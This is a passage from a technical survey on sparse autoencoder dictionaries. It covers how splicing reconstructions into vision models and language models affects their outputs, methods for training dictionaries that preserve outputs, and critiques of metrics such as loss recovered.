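Grant and colleagues replayed recorded activations on a UR10e arm. Their experiment did not use a dictionary, but it shows how little error a physical task can tolerate. Moving an object by about a centimeter made the replayed grasp fail. The noise that a replay leaves in π0.5's actions also mattered more on the arm than in simulation, where it hardly affected the main score, which compared only the directions of the movements. The arm carried out the exact values, including gripper commands that were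 too large, so Grant and colleagues had to reuse the noise from the original recording.

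## Splicing dictionaries into vision models

Robot policies use a vision model to process camera images, and researchers also train dictionaries on standalone vision models. Replacing activations with their reconstructions can reduce an image classifier's accuracy by anywhere from nothing to almost half. The drop depends heavily on which tokens the splice replaces, and some published loss figures barely reflect it.

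### Patches and the CLS token

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each one into a token. Most of the experiments below use CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images to text. Its ViT-B/32 version has 12 layers and divides an image into 49 patches. It also adds a CLS token, which starts as the same vector for every image and gathers information from the patches layer by layer. Every token can attend to every other, so an error in one patch's token can spread to all the others.

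CLIP's output comes from the CLS token alone. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector with the vector of a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a tractor", and picks the class with the highest cosine similarity. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training on the list of classes. Other vision models output class scores directly, and image generators output a picture.

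Some splices do little or no harm, even with a bad dictionary. In the first layers, the CLS token holds almost no information about the image, so a poor reconstruction loses little. After the last layer, the patches no longer affect CLIP's output, so replacing them changes nothing. In the layers between, patches are partly redundant because neighboring ones often show the same sky or grass. Many vision transformers also have a few patches, usually in plain background areas, whose activation vectors have far larger norms than the rest. These can distort explained variance, as massive activations do in language models.

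Vision dictionaries also tend to use many more active entries. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) released dictionaries with 49,152 entries for every layer of CLIP as part of *Prisma*, a toolkit for interpreting vision models. Those trained with an L1 penalty on all tokens explained about 98% of the variance in most layers, but used between 1,100 and 2,100 entries per token. The activation has only 768 numbers, so 768 independent directions could rebuild it perfectly. Codes this dense are hardly sparse, which makes their high explained variance less impressive.

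The count also depends on the token. In the CLS token, it rose from 27 in layer 1 to 1,189 in layer 11, the last layer. According to the same group's *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), patches near the center of the image use more entries than those at the edges. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the high counts could arise because CLIP has only about 50 tokens for a whole image, so each has to hold more than a word does. They also suggest that the training methods, which come from language models, may not suit images.

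### Splices that lower the loss

The table shows what happened when Joseph and colleagues spliced in two sets of dictionaries, one layer at a time. The CLIP dictionaries are TopK with 64 active entries and replace only the CLS token. The dictionaries for DINO, an image model trained without labels, use an L1 penalty and replace all tokens.

| Layer | CLIP, explained variance | CLIP, change in loss | DINO, explained variance | DINO, active entries | DINO, change in loss |
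|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0.0000 | 98% | 507 | +0.051 |
| 2 | 96% | 0.0000 | 95% | 812 | +0.121 |
| 5 | 93% | 0.0000 | 98% | 1,001 | −0.010 |
| 7 | 90% | −0.0001 | 98% | 1,086 | −0.016 |
| 8 | 87% | −0.0002 | 90% | 530 | +0.093 |
| 10 | 86% | −0.0018 | 99% | 835 | −0.001 |
| 11 | 84% | −0.0044 | 99% | 1,085 | +0.026 |

Splicing in dictionaries lowered CLIP's loss at layers 7 to 11 and DINO's at layers 4 to 7 and layer 10. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the dictionaries may remove noise, but they do not establish the cause.

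The CLIP improvements are weak evidence of better classification because of the scale of the loss. The original model scores 6.762, and the model with zeroed activations scores 6.908. The second number is ln 1000, the loss from guessing evenly among 1,000 classes. By this measure the intact model is hardly better than a guess, although CLIP is a good classifier. The likely reason is that the loss uses raw cosine similarities, whereas CLIP normally multiplies them by about 100 before turning them into probabilities. Without that factor,

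loss ≈ ln 1000 + (average similarity over all classes) − (similarity to the correct class)

so 6.762 means that the correct class is about 0.15 more similar to the image than the average class is. This says little about the closest rival, which decides whether the answer is right. Suppose the correct class has a similarity of 0.30, one rival has 0.29, and the other 998 classes have 0.15. If a splice changes the first two to 0.31 and 0.32, the loss falls from 6.758 to 6.748, but the answer is now wrong. With the factor of 100, the loss would have risen from 0.31 to 1.31.

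Another of their measures, apparently the cosine similarity between the original and spliced outputs, supports this caution. It falls from almost exactly 1 in the early layers to 0.949 at layer 11, so the output changed most, by an angle of about 18 degrees, at the layer where the loss improved most.

DINO's losses have a more useful range, from about 1.9 for the original model to about 7 with zeroed activations. The dictionaries at layers 0 and 5 both explain 98% of the variance, but splicing in the one at layer 0 raises the loss, while the one at layer 5 lowers it slightly. Explained variance is still somewhat informative, since the dictionary with the lowest value, at layer 8, causes one of the largest increases in loss.

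Loss recovered hides damage in vision models, as it does in language models. In the steering paper, Joseph and colleagues spliced L1 dictionaries into CLIP's MLP outputs. This raised the loss by 0.09 at layer 0 and by 1.11, twelve times as much, at layer 1. Yet loss recovered was 90% at layer 0 and 91% at layer 1, because zeroing the layer 1 MLP's output raised the loss to 16.3.

The same paper lists TopK dictionaries that recover 100% of the loss at every layer tested but explain only 68 to 83% of the variance. They are labeled as covering all tokens. However, only the CLS token affects the loss at the last layer, and replacing it with such a poor reconstruction should have changed the loss at least slightly. The splice probably left the CLS token unchanged, which would guarantee a perfect score at that layer.

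### Zero-shot accuracy

In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) trained TopK dictionaries on CLIP's CLS token, using unlabeled images from the same dataset they then tested on. They used CIFAR-100 (100 everyday categories), CUB-200 (200 bird species) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 varied categories). The dictionaries had 64 active entries for ViT-B/32 and 256 for ViT-B/16, which uses smaller image patches.

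| Treatment of the CLS token | CIFAR-100, B/32 | CIFAR-100, B/16 | CUB-200, B/32 | CUB-200, B/16 | Tiny-ImageNet, B/32 | Tiny-ImageNet, B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splice | 61.1% | 64.0% | 51.8% | 55.1% | 56.6% | 61.1% |
| Replaced at the last layer | 58.2% | 63.4% | 48.1% | 51.4% | 36.3% | 54.8% |
| Replaced at every layer | 58.0% | 64.1% | 47.5% | 51.8% | 30.6% | 53.0% |
| Replaced at the last layer, code × 1.5 | 62.7% | 66.8% | 49.4% | 53.3% | 39.5% | 58.8% |
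| Edit added to the original | 64.5% | 68.1% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 58.1% | 62.9% |

Replacing the last CLS activation lowered accuracy in all six cases. Joseph and colleagues had found that the same kind of splice, also with 64 active entries, lowered the loss on ViT-B/32. The dictionaries and test images differ, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but the contrast is a good reason not to assume that the lower loss meant higher accuracy.

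Replacing the CLS token at all 12 layers usually did little more harm than replacing it only at the last layer. The main exception was Tiny-ImageNet on ViT-B/32. The overall pattern fits the idea that early CLS activations contain little information to lose.

The last row of the table uses residual write-back. Chatzoudis and colleagues amplify every active entry and add the resulting change to the original activation. In the notation of the earlier sections, the new activation is

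h + α(ĥ − c) = c + (1 + α)(ĥ − c) + e

where c is the decoder's bias, which is close to the average activation. They then rescale the result to its original length. The best setting for CIFAR-100 on ViT-B/32 was α = 1.05, which roughly doubles the part that the dictionary reconstructs and leaves the error e as it was. The error therefore keeps about half of its former weight relative to the rest.

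This rule improved accuracy in every case, so keeping the error clearly helps. It is less clear how much the dictionary contributes. Moving an activation away from the average makes an image's distinctive content stand out, and h + α(h − c) does this without a dictionary. Chatzoudis and colleagues did not test this control. Amplification can help even when the error is dropped, since on CIFAR-100 it more than made up for the loss from replacement (fourth row).

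FVU did identify a dictionary that was unfit for one set of images. A single dictionary trained on all three datasets had an FVU of about 0.21 on CIFAR-100 and 0.44 on Tiny-ImageNet, and the residual rule raised ViT-B/32's accuracy by more than 3 points on both. On CUB-200, the FVU was 1.93, worse than always outputting the average, and accuracy fell by 3 points. Smaller differences in FVU were misleading. In another experiment, Chatzoudis and colleagues added a training term that used class labels to pull the codes of same-class images together. As they strengthened this term, FVU rose from 0.34 to 0.57, but accuracy after steering also rose, from 68.8% to 70.8%.

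### An aircraft classifier with an explained variance of 0.9978

Many vision papers use dictionaries mainly to find interpretable features. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that researchers should also test these interpretations with controlled experiments, changing a feature and observing the effect. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this approach to ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network that recognized 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained a dictionary with 8,192 entries on the 7 × 7 grid of activations from the network's last stage.

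Sharma's main measure of quality is explained variance, which was 0.9978 on test images. Sharma doesn't report how many entries were active, so the code may not have been very sparse. Sharma ran unedited reconstructions through the classifier, but only as a baseline for ablations, and gives no accuracy for the spliced model.

The classifier's accuracy with the dictionary spliced in is probably close to the original. The classifier averages the activations at all 49 positions immediately after the splice, so errors that differ between positions partly cancel. A mean-pooled dictionary, which made two robot policies collapse, would be safe here because if it reconstructed the average perfectly, copying that average to all 49 positions would leave the classifier's output unchanged.

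In the ablations, the model's predictions depended little on single entries. Sharma chose eight entries with recognizable subjects, such as landing gear or cabin windows, and tested each on the 50 patches that activated it most. Zeroing an entry at all 49 positions lowered the correct class's score by 0.098 on average, relative to the unedited reconstruction, and never changed the predicted class. Blurring the surrounding 3 × 3 region of the image lowered the score by 4.5 and changed the prediction in 22% of cases. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the blur removes everything in that region rather than a single entry.

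### Turning edited activations back into pictures

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) used a separate network, an image decoder, to turn a vision model's patch activations back into a picture. A researcher can then edit a dictionary entry and see how the picture changes, for example a bird's tail feathers becoming whiter. The edits used residual write-back, so the pictures don't show the effect of the dictionary's reconstruction error.

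One of their experiments compared two ways of strengthening a chosen dictionary entry in the CLS token of DINOv3, a successor to DINO. The image decoder reads only the patches, so an edit to the CLS token would be invisible in the picture. Gu and colleagues instead edited the patches before the last layer, in one of two ways:

- The dense edit follows the gradient, the direction that raises the chosen entry fastest.
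- The sparse edit approximates the gradient with a limited number of patch-dictionary directions, chosen from entries that are active in the image.

They measured the chosen entry twice, first inside the model and then after decoding the edited patches into a picture and running it through the model again. In the table, the sparse edits use 256 directions, and the image error is the mean squared difference between the pictures decoded with and without the edit.

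| Edit | Length before last layer | Length after last layer | Change in entry, inside model | Change in entry, from new picture | Image error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, weak | 141 | 4,164 | 180.9 | 28.7 | 0.0046 |
| Sparse, weak | 141 | 442 | 50.7 | 12.6 | 0.00004 |
| Dense, strong | 422 | 16,025 | 342.5 | −18.5 | 0.055 |
| Sparse, strong | 422 | 1,576 | 99.8 | 33.9 | 0.0003 |

Inside the model, the dense edit was about three and a half times as effective at both strengths. The strong dense edit failed only after decoding, when its effect reversed.

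Much of that reversal comes from the image decoder. The last layer amplified the dense edit far more than the sparse one, so at the higher strength the decoder received a change ten times as large. The decoder then produced a badly distorted picture that no longer activated the chosen entry. Using the unedited picture as a baseline corrects for the decoder's ordinary errors, but not for its failures on unusual activations. The reversal therefore doesn't show that DINOv3 itself responds badly to dense edits.

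Comparing the weak dense edit with the strong sparse edit is fairer because they have similar effects on the new picture. The sparse edit had a slightly larger effect with about one fourteenth of the image error, which is decent evidence that dictionary directions are better for producing clean pictures. Control over single patch entries was still poor. After decoding and re-encoding, the edited entry had moved in the intended direction only 64% of the time.

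### How far the results match those from language models

Errors build up across layers in both kinds of model. Chatzoudis and colleagues steered the CLS token in ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100, where the unmodified model had an accuracy of 64.0%. Accuracy was 68.1% when they steered at the last layer, 65.7% at the last two and 59.4% at the last three.

The effect of depth is harder to compare. DINO's loss increased most at layers 1, 2 and 8. The damage at layers 1 and 2 resembles that in Llama-3-8B, where early splices did the most damage, but DINO's dictionaries at all three layers also explained less variance than most of the others. For CLIP's CLS token, early splices did less damage than later ones because the early activations contain so little information.

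None of these CLIP and DINO experiments compares dictionary errors with random errors of the same length, and none reports output KL. It is therefore an open question whether vision dictionaries make unusually harmful errors.

There is even less evidence for image generators. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) uses dictionary features to steer a diffusion model's images, but this tests the effect of an edit, not of the reconstruction error. In the closest test, the *DifFRACT* experiment, replacing MLPs with transcoders changed only the finer details of the images. That result may not carry over to an SAE on the residual stream.

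## Training dictionaries to preserve outputs

Researchers trained most of the dictionaries in the earlier sections to minimize squared error, then measured the effect on the network's output. They can also train a dictionary to minimize that effect directly. With the same number of active entries, this reduces the loss added by splicing in the reconstructions by anywhere from 20% to more than half. But a network can produce the same output from very different activations, so less added loss doesn't guarantee a better account of how the network works.

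The methods differ in what they train and in what the gradient passes through on its way there:

| Method | Loss, apart from sparsity | What is trained | Path of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | Squared error | Dictionary | Dictionary only |
| End-to-end SAE | Output KL, sometimes with errors at later layers | Dictionary | Later layers, then dictionary |
| KL fine-tuning | Output KL and squared error | Dictionary, at the end of ordinary training | Later layers, then dictionary |
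| Low-rank adapters | Output KL | Small corrections to the network | The network, around a fixed dictionary |
| Decoder-preserving SAE | Squared error and readout distortion | Dictionary | A regression, then dictionary |

### Training through the later layers

An ordinary dictionary trains on stored activations, so the later layers never have to run. In the end-to-end training of Braun and colleagues, the reconstruction takes the activation's place and the network continues to its next-token probabilities. The loss is

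loss = output KL + φ‖z‖₁

where φ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. The gradient starts at the probabilities, passes back through every layer after the splice, and then reaches the decoder and the encoder. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The toy network from the first section shows how this differs from squared error. Its activation was (2, 1, 0.5), its score for "yes" was h₁ + 4h₃ − 2, and the TopK dictionary with two active entries gave the reconstruction (2, 1, 0). The gradient of the squared error with respect to the reconstruction is 2(ĥ − h) = (0, 0, −1), so training raises only the third number. The gradient of output KL is the gap between the two probabilities of "yes" times the sensitivity of the score to each number:

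(0.50 − 0.88) × (1, 0, 4) = (−0.38, 0, −1.52)

Training on output KL raises both the third number and the first, even though the first was already correct, because raising either one moves the probability back toward 88%.

Braun and colleagues trained dictionaries for GPT-2 small on about 400 million tokens. The table compares dictionaries that increase the model's loss by roughly the same amount when their reconstructions are spliced in. It lists the average number of active entries, followed by the loss increase in brackets. The last column is for a variant that also matches the activations at later layers.

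| Layer | Squared error | Output KL | Output KL and later activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.5 (0.016) | 33.4 (0.020) | 36.2 (0.015) |
| 6 | 69.4 (0.144) | 27.5 (0.145) | 36.8 (0.124) |
| 10 | 162.7 (0.122) | 62.3 (0.131) | 70.2 (0.144) |

For the same increase in the model's loss, ordinary dictionaries needed about twice as many active entries or more. At equal sparsity in layer 6, splicing in either kind of end-to-end dictionary raised the loss less than 45% as much as splicing in an ordinary one. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but the extra computation doesn't explain the gap, because ordinary dictionaries hardly improved with more entries or twice the data.

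Part of the saving seems to come from dropping distinctions that help reconstruct activations but matter little for the prediction. In one group of entries that Braun and colleagues inspected by hand, the ordinary dictionary had separate entries for the "by" in "goes by", "led by" and "posted by". The last variant's entries responded to "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts.

A clearer case involves the main direction of the activations, which carries the massive values at the first token. In layer 10, the ordinary dictionary had a cluster of 593 entries pointing partly away from this direction, while the variant had only two entries in the same region. The variant reproduced the component along the main direction almost perfectly at the first position (a correlation of 0.996) but poorly at the others (0.262). Braun and colleagues tested whether this mattered by replacing the component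 at the later positions with values from unrelated text. The output KL was only 0.01, less than when they did the same with any other of the first 30 principal components. So in this layer, the bypass repair, which carries the exact component at every position, preserves information at the later positions that has little effect on the output.

### The right output by another route

Output KL does not constrain how the network arrives at its answer. In the toy network, the reconstruction (0, 0, 1) gives a score of 0 + 4 − 2 = 2, the same as the original activation. It needs only one active entry and has an output KL of zero. Its squared error is 5.25, the same as if the dictionary had output all zeros. The first and third numbers contributed equally to the original score, while only the third contributes to this one. A researcher who trusted the dictionary would conclude that the first number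 has no influence on the answer.

Braun and colleagues found two signs that this happens in GPT-2. At every later layer, dictionaries trained on output KL alone produced activations much further from the originals than ordinary dictionaries did. They also learned quite different entries when trained from a different random seed, while ordinary dictionaries learned similar ones. If several sets of directions reproduce the output equally well, we cannot tell from the output alone which directions the network uses.

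The variant in the last column reduces this freedom with a third term:

loss = output KL + φ‖z‖₁ + (β / (N − l)) Σ ‖ĥ⁽ᵏ⁾ − h⁽ᵏ⁾‖²

Here N is the number of layers, l is the layer with the dictionary, and the sum runs over the layers k after it. The activation h⁽ᵏ⁾ comes from the original network and ĥ⁽ᵏ⁾ from the spliced one. The sum has no term for layer l itself, so the dictionary can still leave out whatever the later layers do not use. The variant needs a few more active entries, but its errors in the late layers are almost the same as an ordinary dictionary's. Its entries are also similar from one seed to the next.

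Both kinds of end-to-end dictionary also produce very short reconstructions. At layer 6, excluding the first position, the average reconstruction was 92% as long as the original with ordinary training, 31% with output KL alone and 56% with the variant. At layer 10, the figures were 91%, 15% and 32%. This shrinkage does little harm because the network normalizes its activations. That helps explain why Lee and Heimersheim found large but fairly harmless errors in these dictionaries, although the reconstructions' directions were also less accurate.

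The shrinkage changes the balance in the residual stream. If an activation shrinks to 31% of its original length, an update that was one tenth as long as the activation becomes about a third as long, so later layers have more influence. Shrinkage also makes ablations under residual write-back less complete. If every entry's weight shrinks to 31% of its correct value, 69% of the ablated direction stays in the activation.

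### A short fine-tune at the end

Running the whole network at every training step is expensive. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen trains on squared error as usual and adds output KL only for the last 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run. The loss for this last stage is

loss = ½(‖h − ĥ‖² + α · output KL), with α = ‖h − ĥ‖² / output KL

Training recomputes α for every batch, which keeps the two terms equal. Their average is then as large as the original squared error, so a sparsity penalty tuned for ordinary training keeps roughly the right weight. The rescaling matters because the squared error was 50 to 1,000 times as large as the output KL, depending on the model, the layer and the scale of the activations.

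The gradient has to treat α as a constant, since otherwise output KL would cancel out of the loss. With α held constant,

gradient = ½‖h − ĥ‖² × (∇ log ‖h − ĥ‖² + ∇ log KL)

and lowering output KL by 1% counts for as much as lowering the squared error by 1%.

The fine-tune reduced the loss added by splicing in the autoencoder by 20 to 50% on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. Karvonen compared it with end-to-end training that used both loss terms from the start, giving each method the same 500 million tokens in the same order. On Gemma 2 2B, the fine-tune did as well or better with 40, 80 and 160 active entries, in about half the time. With 20 active entries, it did worse and had not finished converging. With 160, training on squared error alone did about as well as end-to-end training, so training on outputs seems to help most when few entries can be active.

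The saving in compute can be much larger than half. End-to-end training needs two forward passes and a backward pass, which together take about four times as much compute as one forward pass. Ordinary training on a middle layer can stop the forward pass halfway, and six dictionaries can share the same stored activations. Collecting activations for all six then takes 1/48 of the compute that end-to-end training would need for its passes, since 4 × 2 × 6 = 48.

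The squared-error term in the fine-tune does little or no harm to the spliced model's loss. When Karvonen fine-tuned on output KL alone, the loss was practically the same, but the squared error was much higher. As in GPT-2, training on the output alone lets the dictionary drift, and a second term can limit that drift without making the predictions worse.

Other groups have since adopted the method. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, used it for a few of their Gemma 3 dictionaries, with an adjustable weight on output KL. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports that the method can also improve transcoders when they run inside the model.

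### Changing the model instead of the dictionary

The adapters of Chen and colleagues leave the dictionary as it is and correct the network around it. Each weight matrix W in the network gets an addition AB, where A is tall and narrow and B is short and wide:

Wx becomes Wx + ABx

If A has r columns, the correction has rank r, so it can change W's output along at most r directions. Training updates only A and B, again using output KL as the loss. The corrections can cover every layer with a TopK dictionary, but with a JumpReLU dictionary they have to come after the splice, because earlier corrections could change the number of active entries.

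After training on 15 million tokens, the adapters removed 30 to 55% of the increase in loss caused by splicing in Gemma Scope dictionaries of various sizes, sparsities and layers. The models ranged from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the adapters removed a larger share in the larger models. An ordinary dictionary with adapters took 12 hours to bring the spliced Gemma 2 2B down to a loss of 2.57, while end-to-end training took 243 hours. On Llama 3.2 1B, end-to-end training eventually reached a lower loss than the adapters did, 2.67 compared with 2.70.

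The drawback is that the researcher is then studying a different network. Suppose that in the toy network the third number is usually a quarter of the first, as it is in (2, 1, 0.5). An adapter could then change the score from h₁ + 4h₃ − 2 to 2h₁ − 2. With the reconstruction (2, 1, 0), the new score is 2, and the probability of "yes" returns to 88%. But the new score depends only on the first number, while the original also used the third. Ablating the first direction would therefore have a larger effect in the corrected network than in the original, and the outputs on ordinary inputs would not reveal this difference.

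Chen and colleagues answer part of this concern. Activations after the splice were slightly closer to the original ones with the adapters than without them, so there was no sign that the model computed its outputs through different activations, as output KL causes in end-to-end dictionaries. They also point out that splicing in a dictionary already changes the network, and that the adapters bring its outputs closer to the original. This defense is good for work that only needs accurate outputs, but weaker for circuit analysis, because they did not test whether adapted models lead to more faithful circuits.

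The improvement was uneven, and the loss got worse on 37% of tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Gemma 2 9B scored 70.0% without a dictionary and 64.2% with one. Adapters raised the score with the dictionary to 65.7%, recovering about a quarter of the drop. Without the dictionary, the adapted 9B model scored 68.8%, and the adapted 2B model scored 50.0%, compared with 49.3% for the original 2B model. These differences are small, but the adapters still change the model when the dictionary is removed.

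### Gains that do not add up

Karvonen found that combining the dictionary fine-tune with the adapters helped only slightly more than using either alone, which suggests that they correct many of the same errors. Karvonen also tested a small linear layer after the dictionary. It replaces the reconstruction ĥ with ĥ + UVĥ, where U and V are narrow matrices like A and B. This layer alone gave about 60% of the improvement from the full fine-tune, but adding it to the fine-tune gave almost no further improvement.

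Even a rank-2 adapter on the dictionary's own weights captured more than half of the benefit of the full fine-tune. Karvonen concludes that training on squared error leaves a common error that several methods can easily remove. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' earlier result that correcting just the next layer gave most of the benefit. It is also consistent with the finding that a linear map can predict about half of a dictionary's error, though a rank-2 correction could capture only a small part of that map. Nobody has identified the directions involved.

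Another possible reason the gains do not add up is that a code with a fixed number of active entries can convey only so much about the output, and each method may be approaching that limit. Full end-to-end training chooses all its entries anew, yet it reached about the same loss as the fine-tune on Gemma 2 2B. End-to-end training's lower loss on Llama 3.2 1B suggests that adapters, at least, can stop short of the limit.

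Under either explanation, only part of the loss added by splicing in the autoencoder is easy to correct. The fine-tune leaves 50 to 80% of it, and the adapters leave 45 to 70%.

### Preserving readouts

A different objective avoids running the network altogether. Deshpande's decoder-preserving SAEs protect linear readouts, meaning regressions fitted to the activations. ("Decoder" here means such a readout, not the decoder of the SAE.)

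Let X be a matrix with the activations of n tokens as its rows, and let y be a list of n target values, such as 1 for tokens inside a quotation and 0 for the others. Ridge regression finds weights that predict y from X while penalizing large weights, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Its predictions are

K_X y, with K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

The same regression on the reconstructions X̂ predicts K_X̂ y. The readout distortion is the squared distance between the two sets of predictions:

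distortion(y) = ‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖²

The training loss is the squared error plus a distortion term with a small weight. This term is the total distortion over random targets y, divided by the total squared length of the original predictions. The gradient passes through the regression on X̂ and into the dictionary. Training runs entirely on stored activations, and the distortion term made each step only 21% slower.

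Deshpande uses a small example to prove that squared error and sparsity leave readouts undetermined. The example has two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a dictionary with the same two directions. Reconstruction A stretches only the first activation, to (1.5, 0), and reconstruction B stretches only the second, to (0, 1.5). Both have a squared error of 0.25 and use one active entry per activation.

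With λ = 0.5, the regression predicts t²/(t² + 1) for a target of 1 on an activation of length t and 0 on the other. This gives 0.50 at length 1 and 0.69 at length 1.5:

| Target | Original | Reconstruction A | Reconstruction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the first activation, 0 for the second | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0 for the first activation, 1 for the second | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Each reconstruction distorts the readout that the other preserves. The argument holds for every λ above zero because the prediction always rises with t. The average distortion over random targets is the same for A and B, so they can't be distinguished by a single average score either.

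Readout distortion could not replace squared error entirely. It is zero whenever X̂ is a rotated or mirrored copy of X, because a new regression can undo the change, but the network's later layers cannot undo it. For example, swapping the first and third numbers of every activation in the toy network would preserve all linear readouts, but would turn (2, 1, 0.5) into (0.5, 1, 2) and raise the probability of "yes" from 88% to 99.8%. The squared-error term keeps the reconstruction in the coordinates that the later layers use.

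Deshpande trained three pairs of dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, each with about 32 active entries. Both dictionaries in a pair started from the same weights and were trained on the same tokens, but only one used the extra term. The table gives that dictionary's results relative to the other's.

| Pair | Readout distortion | Squared error | Ratio of output KL | Accuracy on indirect objects |
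|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.6% | −0.25% | 0.991 | −2.39 points |
| 2 | −11.4% | −0.33% | 0.974 | −0.88 points |
| 3 | −10.8% | −0.12% | 0.978 | −1.51 points |

The last column is for indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Anna and Ben went to the park, Ben gave the ball to", and the correct next word is "Anna", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 got 99.66% of the 2,048 prompts right without a splice.

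Output KL and accuracy on this task can both fall because ordinary text rarely depends on this skill, so a small improvement elsewhere can offset the damage in the average. None of these dictionaries was trained on output KL, so the result doesn't show that such training harms the task. But a lower average output KL doesn't guarantee that a dictionary preserves a specific behavior.

Readouts were clearly better with the new dictionaries for 67 to 69% of random targets and clearly better with the ordinary ones for about 9 to 10%. In a single pair of dictionaries for Pythia-160M, classifiers restricted to five entries did very slightly worse with the new dictionary, so better readouts from the whole reconstruction did not make individual entries more informative.

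A researcher who knows in advance which readouts matter can give them more weight. On synthetic data, this weighting reduced distortion within the chosen family of targets by 25% without increasing the squared error. Nobody seems to have tried it on a language model with targets for a task like the one about Anna and Ben.

### Matching the model or matching the text

Output KL rewards a dictionary for reproducing the model's mistakes, whereas a loss on the true next token would reward it for correcting them. *ScopeSAE* uses the true next token less directly, to choose which activations to train on. For each token, it picks, from nine layers of Llama 3.2 1B, the layer whose activation contributes most to the probability of the correct next token. It then trains a single dictionary on the chosen activations with squared error, and chooses layers in the same way when it splices in the reconstructions.

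With 64 active entries, this lowered the loss by 0.20 compared with the original model, while an ordinary TopK dictionary at a fixed layer raised it by 0.10. *ScopeSAE* notes that the activation depends only on earlier text, but the choice of layer depends on the next token. A choice among nine layers can reveal up to ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats about that token, eleven times the 0.20 reduction in loss. The spliced model's loss is therefore not comparable with the loss of a model that predicts the token without this information.

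### What output training may cost

The main objection to output training is that it improves the average prediction but makes dictionaries worse at what people want them for, which is finding interpretable features that the network uses.

Braun and colleagues tested interpretability by having a language model describe a dictionary entry from the texts that activate it most, then measuring how well another model could predict the entry's activations from that description. Their variant that is also trained to match later activations scored about the same as ordinary dictionaries of similar sparsity. Compared with ordinary dictionaries that raise the model's loss by a similar amount when spliced in, it scored higher at layers 2 and 6 and about the same at layer 10. Braun and colleagues did not report scores for dictionaries trained on output KL alone, to which the objection applies most.

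Evidence for that case comes from a larger model. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of dictionary on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 144 million tokens. They measured interpretability in a similar way and also tested coverage, meaning whether a single entry could identify an attribute of the user, such as being married. The interpretability of dictionaries trained on output KL stopped improving at about 72 million tokens, and their coverage declined with more data. Ordinary dictionaries with 50 active entries kept improving and overtook the other methods. Huang and colleagues suggest that output KL may be too easy to minimize and so stop providing a useful training signal. However, their training runs were short and did not include a term for squared error or later activations.

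Adding squared error does not completely remove the problem. Dictionaries that Karvonen trained on both terms from the start had about the same loss as the fine-tuned ones but notably lower scores on several SAEBench tests. One of these tests measures whether editing entries can change one fact about a city, such as its location, without changing others, such as its language. The short fine-tune improved this score for ReLU dictionaries but lowered it for TopK dictionaries. It had the opposite effects on removing unwanted correlations from a classifier.

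Output training cannot shuffle activations from different texts, so it uses consecutive tokens, which resemble one another. Karvonen suspects that this partly explains the lower scores, but fine-tuning with batches 16 times as large barely changed them. Another possibility is that the tests give higher scores to tidy features, while the network's own features are more entangled. That could explain the low scores of dictionaries trained with a second loss term. It is a poor explanation for dictionaries trained on output KL alone, because different seeds produce different sets of features, which cannot all match the ones the network uses.

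Adapters do better on the same suite. With them, Gemma 2 2B's scores rose from 0.448 to 0.526 for removing unwanted correlations and from 0.732 to 0.760 for detecting a concept with a single entry, while the interpretability score hardly changed. The dictionary was the same with and without adapters, so the improvement must come from the changed model.

Evidence from larger models remains limited. The adapters have results on models with up to 27 billion parameters, but the detailed comparisons of training objectives stop at 8 billion, and Deshpande's main experiments in 2026 used GPT-2 small. No work from 2026 appears to have compared end-to-end and fine-tuned dictionaries with ordinary ones on a larger model, or tested whether their advantage on average text extends to long generated answers.

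## How to judge a dictionary by the model's behavior

Reconstruction error doesn't measure how a splice changes a model's behavior, so researchers also score the spliced model's outputs. Each of the common scores can miss serious damage. A spliced model can even score better than the original, but the improvement still means that the dictionary has changed the model's behavior.

### Loss recovered

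Loss recovered reveals complete failures. A score near 0 means that replacing the activations with their reconstruction harms the model's predictions about as much as replacing them with zeros, and a negative score means that it harms them more.

Loss recovered is much worse for telling a good splice from a mediocre one. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2, the spliced model 3 and the zeroed model 13. Loss recovered is (13 − 3)/(13 − 2), or 91%. But a rise in loss from 2 to 3 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token has fallen from 13.5% to 5%, which is severe damage. Gao and colleagues criticized the zero baseline in 2024 because it hides such damage. The score also depends on the choice of baseline. If replacing every activation with the average gave a loss of 7, using that as the baseline would give the same splice a score of 80%.

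*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the loss-recovered score, with the zero baseline, to argue that dictionaries work well with up to 73 times fewer learned decoder values. If zeroing the activations raises the loss by 8, each percentage point of loss recovered equals a difference of 0.08 in loss. That is about as much as the loss rises when the dictionaries that Delisle and Tan trained for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 9B are spliced in. Papers that report loss recovered should therefore also give the three losses used to calculate it.

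### Loss measured in training compute

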